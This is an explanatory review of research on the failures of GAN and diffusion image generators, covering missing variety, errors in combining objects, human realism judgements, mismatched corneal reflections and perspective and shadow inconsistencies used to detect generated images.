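Suppose 5% of church photographs contain people, and a generator draws perfect churches but never a person. Pictures without people make up 95% of the photographs and 100% of the generated pictures. If the discriminator receives equal numbers of both, its best estimate of the probability that a picture without people is real is 0.95 / (0.95 + 1), or about 0.49, barely below the 0.50 it would give if the generator were perfect. If the generator instead drew smeared people in 5% of its pictures, the discriminator could learn to rate those pictures close to 0, so the generator is penalized much less for leaving people out than for drawing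 them badly.

Generated images can lack variety even when the generator receives class labels. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2021) describes a test in which Ravuri and Vinyals trained an image classifier only on pictures from a version of BigGAN, then tested it on real photographs. Its accuracy was 27.9% lower than after training on photographs, and the test identified particular classes that BigGAN had failed to capture. FID did not predict the results. Since BigGAN draws whichever class it is given, its images probably lacked variety within each class.

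### Six dots and new combinations

Researchers can't easily tell from photographs of kitchens whether a generator can combine familiar parts in new ways, because nobody has a list of the combinations in the training set. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) made their own training pictures for *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, so they knew exactly what the training set contained.

In one experiment, every training picture contained six coloured dots. The GAN trained on these pictures produced images with between four and nine dots. A variational autoencoder made similar errors, so they are not specific to GAN training.

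The errors in the number of dots depend on the training signal. *Negative Data Augmentation* (2021) gave a GAN pictures with four, five and seven dots as extra examples of fakes, and the generator then kept to six. The network could evidently learn to draw the right number, though ordinary training had not taught it to. The errors therefore don't show that the generator has no variable for number, or that it cannot coordinate dots across the picture.

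Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a GAN would draw combinations of features that were not in its training set. They used pictures of a circle that varied in size, horizontal and vertical position, and the share of it that was red, with about 2,000 possible combinations. A GAN trained on 10 or 20 of these reproduced them almost exactly and drew little else. One trained on about 100 also drew many new combinations. Making the network eight times larger hardly changed the result.

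In a similar experiment with rendered solid objects, the training images showed one pair of shapes in only about a quarter of the possible colour combinations. A GAN trained on 16 combinations of shapes and colours rarely gave this pair a new colouring, but one trained on 81 drew the pair in all colours almost equally often.

Drawing new combinations is better evidence of composition than drawing a realistic kitchen, because a generator that had only memorised its training pictures could not do it. But this evidence is limited to simple properties such as colour, shape and position, and a generator might vary colour independently of shape without having a variable for each object. The ability can also produce mistakes because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, some combinations are missing from the training data for a good reason.

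### How people judge generated rooms

Kallmayer and Võ (2024), in *Anchor objects drive realism while diagnostic objects drive categorization*, asked which objects make a generated room look real and which make it recognisable. They used 150 photographs and 150 pictures from five Progressive GANs, one for each type of room. They did not select the generated pictures for quality.

Fifty people saw each picture for either 50 or 500 milliseconds, followed by scrambled pixels, and decided whether it was real or generated. They later rated the realism of the generated pictures with no time limit. Another 44 people saw generated and real pictures for the same durations and chose the room type from five options.

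Kallmayer and Võ measured performance in the first task by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that an observer finds a random generated picture more suspicious than a random photograph. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.60 at 50 milliseconds and 0.92 at 500 milliseconds. The generated rooms were apparently convincing in their broad arrangement but not in their details. Observers could not use the absence of people to identify generated pictures, because the researchers had replaced all photographs that contained people.

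They then compared two properties of objects. An anchor object is usually large and fixed, and it predicts which smaller objects are nearby and where, as a sink predicts a toothbrush. A diagnostic object indicates the type of room. They used a segmenter to list the objects in each picture, and scored each object on both properties using a database of labelled photographs. A picture's score for each property was the highest score among its objects.

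People rated images with higher anchor scores as more realistic, at both durations and for both photographs and generated rooms. Diagnostic scores had no clear effect on these ratings, but they predicted whether people chose the right type of room, which anchor scores did not. An unrealistic image could therefore still be recognisable as a bedroom.

Anchors had a modest effect, accounting for about 3% of the variation in realism ratings after allowing for the other factors. The design also does not establish whether anchors make images look more realistic. A segmenter is more likely to recognise a cabinet if the generator draws it well, so good drawing could raise both the anchor score and the realism rating. The effect also appeared for photographs, so drawing quality is less likely to explain all of it.

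Removing objects is a more direct test. *The role of anchor objects in scene function understanding* found that people were slower and less accurate at matching a scene to an action when the relevant anchor was missing, partly because the type of scene was harder to recognise. The division between anchors for realism and diagnostic objects for recognition is therefore probably less clear than the 2024 results suggest.

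### Reflections in two eyes

Generated faces can also be checked against the laws of optics, without observers or object counts. In a portrait, both eyes usually face the same distant lights, so the bright reflections on the two corneas should have nearly the same shape. In *Exposing GAN-generated Faces Using Inconsistent Corneal Specular Highlights*, Hu, Li and Lyu (2020) extracted these reflections, aligned them and measured their overlap as intersection over union (IoU). Real faces scored clearly higher than StyleGAN2 faces, whose reflections often differed in number, shape or position.

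The comparison works only if the person faces the camera and the lights are far away and visible to both eyes. A nearby lamp could make a real face fail the comparison. StyleGAN2 was still an improvement. *GAN-generated Faces Detection* (2022) notes that earlier GANs often drew no reflection or a simple white blob.

The overall lighting of GAN faces is close to that of real faces. Boháček and Farid (2023), in *A Geometric and Photometric Exploration of GAN and Diffusion Synthesized Faces*, fitted a three-dimensional model to each face and used it to estimate the surrounding light. According to Farid's *Photo forensics from lighting environments*, nine numbers describe this light, and their values for GAN faces were almost indistinguishable from those for real ones. Faces from diffusion models deviated more.

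The two results are compatible because the nine numbers describe broad shading across a face, while the eye test requires two small patches far apart to match almost pixel by pixel. Karras and colleagues had found that StyleGAN2's coarse features control whether fine detail appears, but largely not its exact position. The generator could therefore make a face bright on the left and still put mismatched reflections in its eyes.

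StyleGAN2 also makes errors within a single eye, so distance is not the only difficulty. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021) found in *Eyes Tell All* that it draws pupils with irregular outlines. *Exploring Specular Reflection Inconsistency for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection* (2026) reports that reflections remain useful for detecting newer fakes, including faces from diffusion models.

### Shadows and vanishing points

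Perspective is a stricter test for rooms, because edges on opposite sides of the picture must agree. A camera with focal length f projects a point (X, Y, Z) in the room to the position (fX/Z, fY/Z) in the picture. Suppose a straight edge starts at this point and recedes in the direction (a, b, c). After t steps along the edge, its horizontal position in the picture is

$$\frac{f(X + ta)}{Z + tc} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{fa}{c} \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

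and its vertical position approaches fb/c in the same way. The starting point has dropped out of the result. All edges with the same direction therefore converge on one vanishing point, whether they belong to the floor or a kitchen counter.

Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, applied this test to 25 kitchens from DALL·E 2, a text-to-image system that is not a GAN. In all 25, the lines between the floor tiles converged correctly to within a few pixels, but the edges of the counters, which should have shared a vanishing point with the tiles, converged somewhere else.

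Similarly, lines drawn from points on a shadow through the matching points on the object should meet where the light source projects into the picture. In 25 pictures of three cubes on a sunny pavement, the lines never met at a single point, although most of the shadows looked plausible.

*Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (Sarkar, Mai and colleagues, 2023) tested geometry on a much larger scale, though all its generated images came from diffusion models rather than GANs. The researchers trained a classifier on pixels and set aside the pictures it could not reliably identify as real or generated. They then trained three classifiers that received no pixels. One used the outlines of objects and their shadows, another used detected line segments, and the third used a map of each pixel's estimated orientation relative to the horizon.

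On pictures where the pixel classifier did little better than chance, the line classifier reached an AUC of 0.82 for indoor scenes, and the orientation classifier reached 0.84 for outdoor scenes. The geometry of the generated pictures therefore differed systematically from that of photographs.

A difference is not necessarily an error, since a generator might, for example, draw more rooms seen straight on, with every line in perfect perspective. Sarkar and colleagues found that simple statistics of the geometric features could already identify generated pictures better than chance, though less well than the trained classifiers. Heat maps of what influenced the classifiers often highlighted visibly wrong shadows and distorted walls, so at least some of the differences were real mistakes. *ControlVP* (2025) also reports inconsistent vanishing points in diffusion models, including some that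 Sarkar and colleagues had tested.

No one seems to have made comparable measurements of rooms generated by GANs. The closest work is *StyLitGAN* (2022), which changes the lighting in StyleGAN's rooms and produces soft shadows, cast shadows and gloss. It evaluates these effects by eye, so they may look right and still fail a geometric test. The depth maps that Bhattad and colleagues obtained from StyleGAN don't establish that the rooms' geometry is accurate either, because a depth map can be roughly right even if the edges of a counter miss their vanishing point.

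Researchers could repeat Farid's kitchen test on StyleGAN, using photographs reduced to the same resolution as a control. If the floor and the counter each had consistent perspective but did not match each other, the generator might be assembling local patterns, or it might have separate variables for the floor and counter but no sufficiently precise variable for the camera they share.

### Mistakes in a generator built from objects

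Some errors occur even when a generator is known to have separate variables for objects. van Steenkiste, Kurach and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Object Compositionality in Generative Adversarial Networks*, built a GAN from several copies of one small generator. In its simplest form, the picture is

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{K} G(z_i)$$

where each of the K latent vectors z<sub>i</sub> can describe a different object. Later versions let these vectors influence one another, add a background generator, and stack the objects in layers so that one can hide another. After training on pictures of three digits, each copy usually drew one digit, although the training data did not mark the separate digits.

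People judged that this GAN drew the correct number of digits more often than ordinary GANs did. FID was a poor measure of this ability. For independent digits, the version with the best FID had four copies that could not influence one another, so it had no way to ensure that exactly three of them drew a digit.

In scenes of solid objects on a plain floor, the composed generator also made some objects appear to float, because it always stacked its layers in the same order, even when an object in a front layer belonged behind another. Someone who saw only the finished image might conclude from a floating cube that the generator had no representation of objects, when it had drawn the cube separately and put it in the wrong layer.
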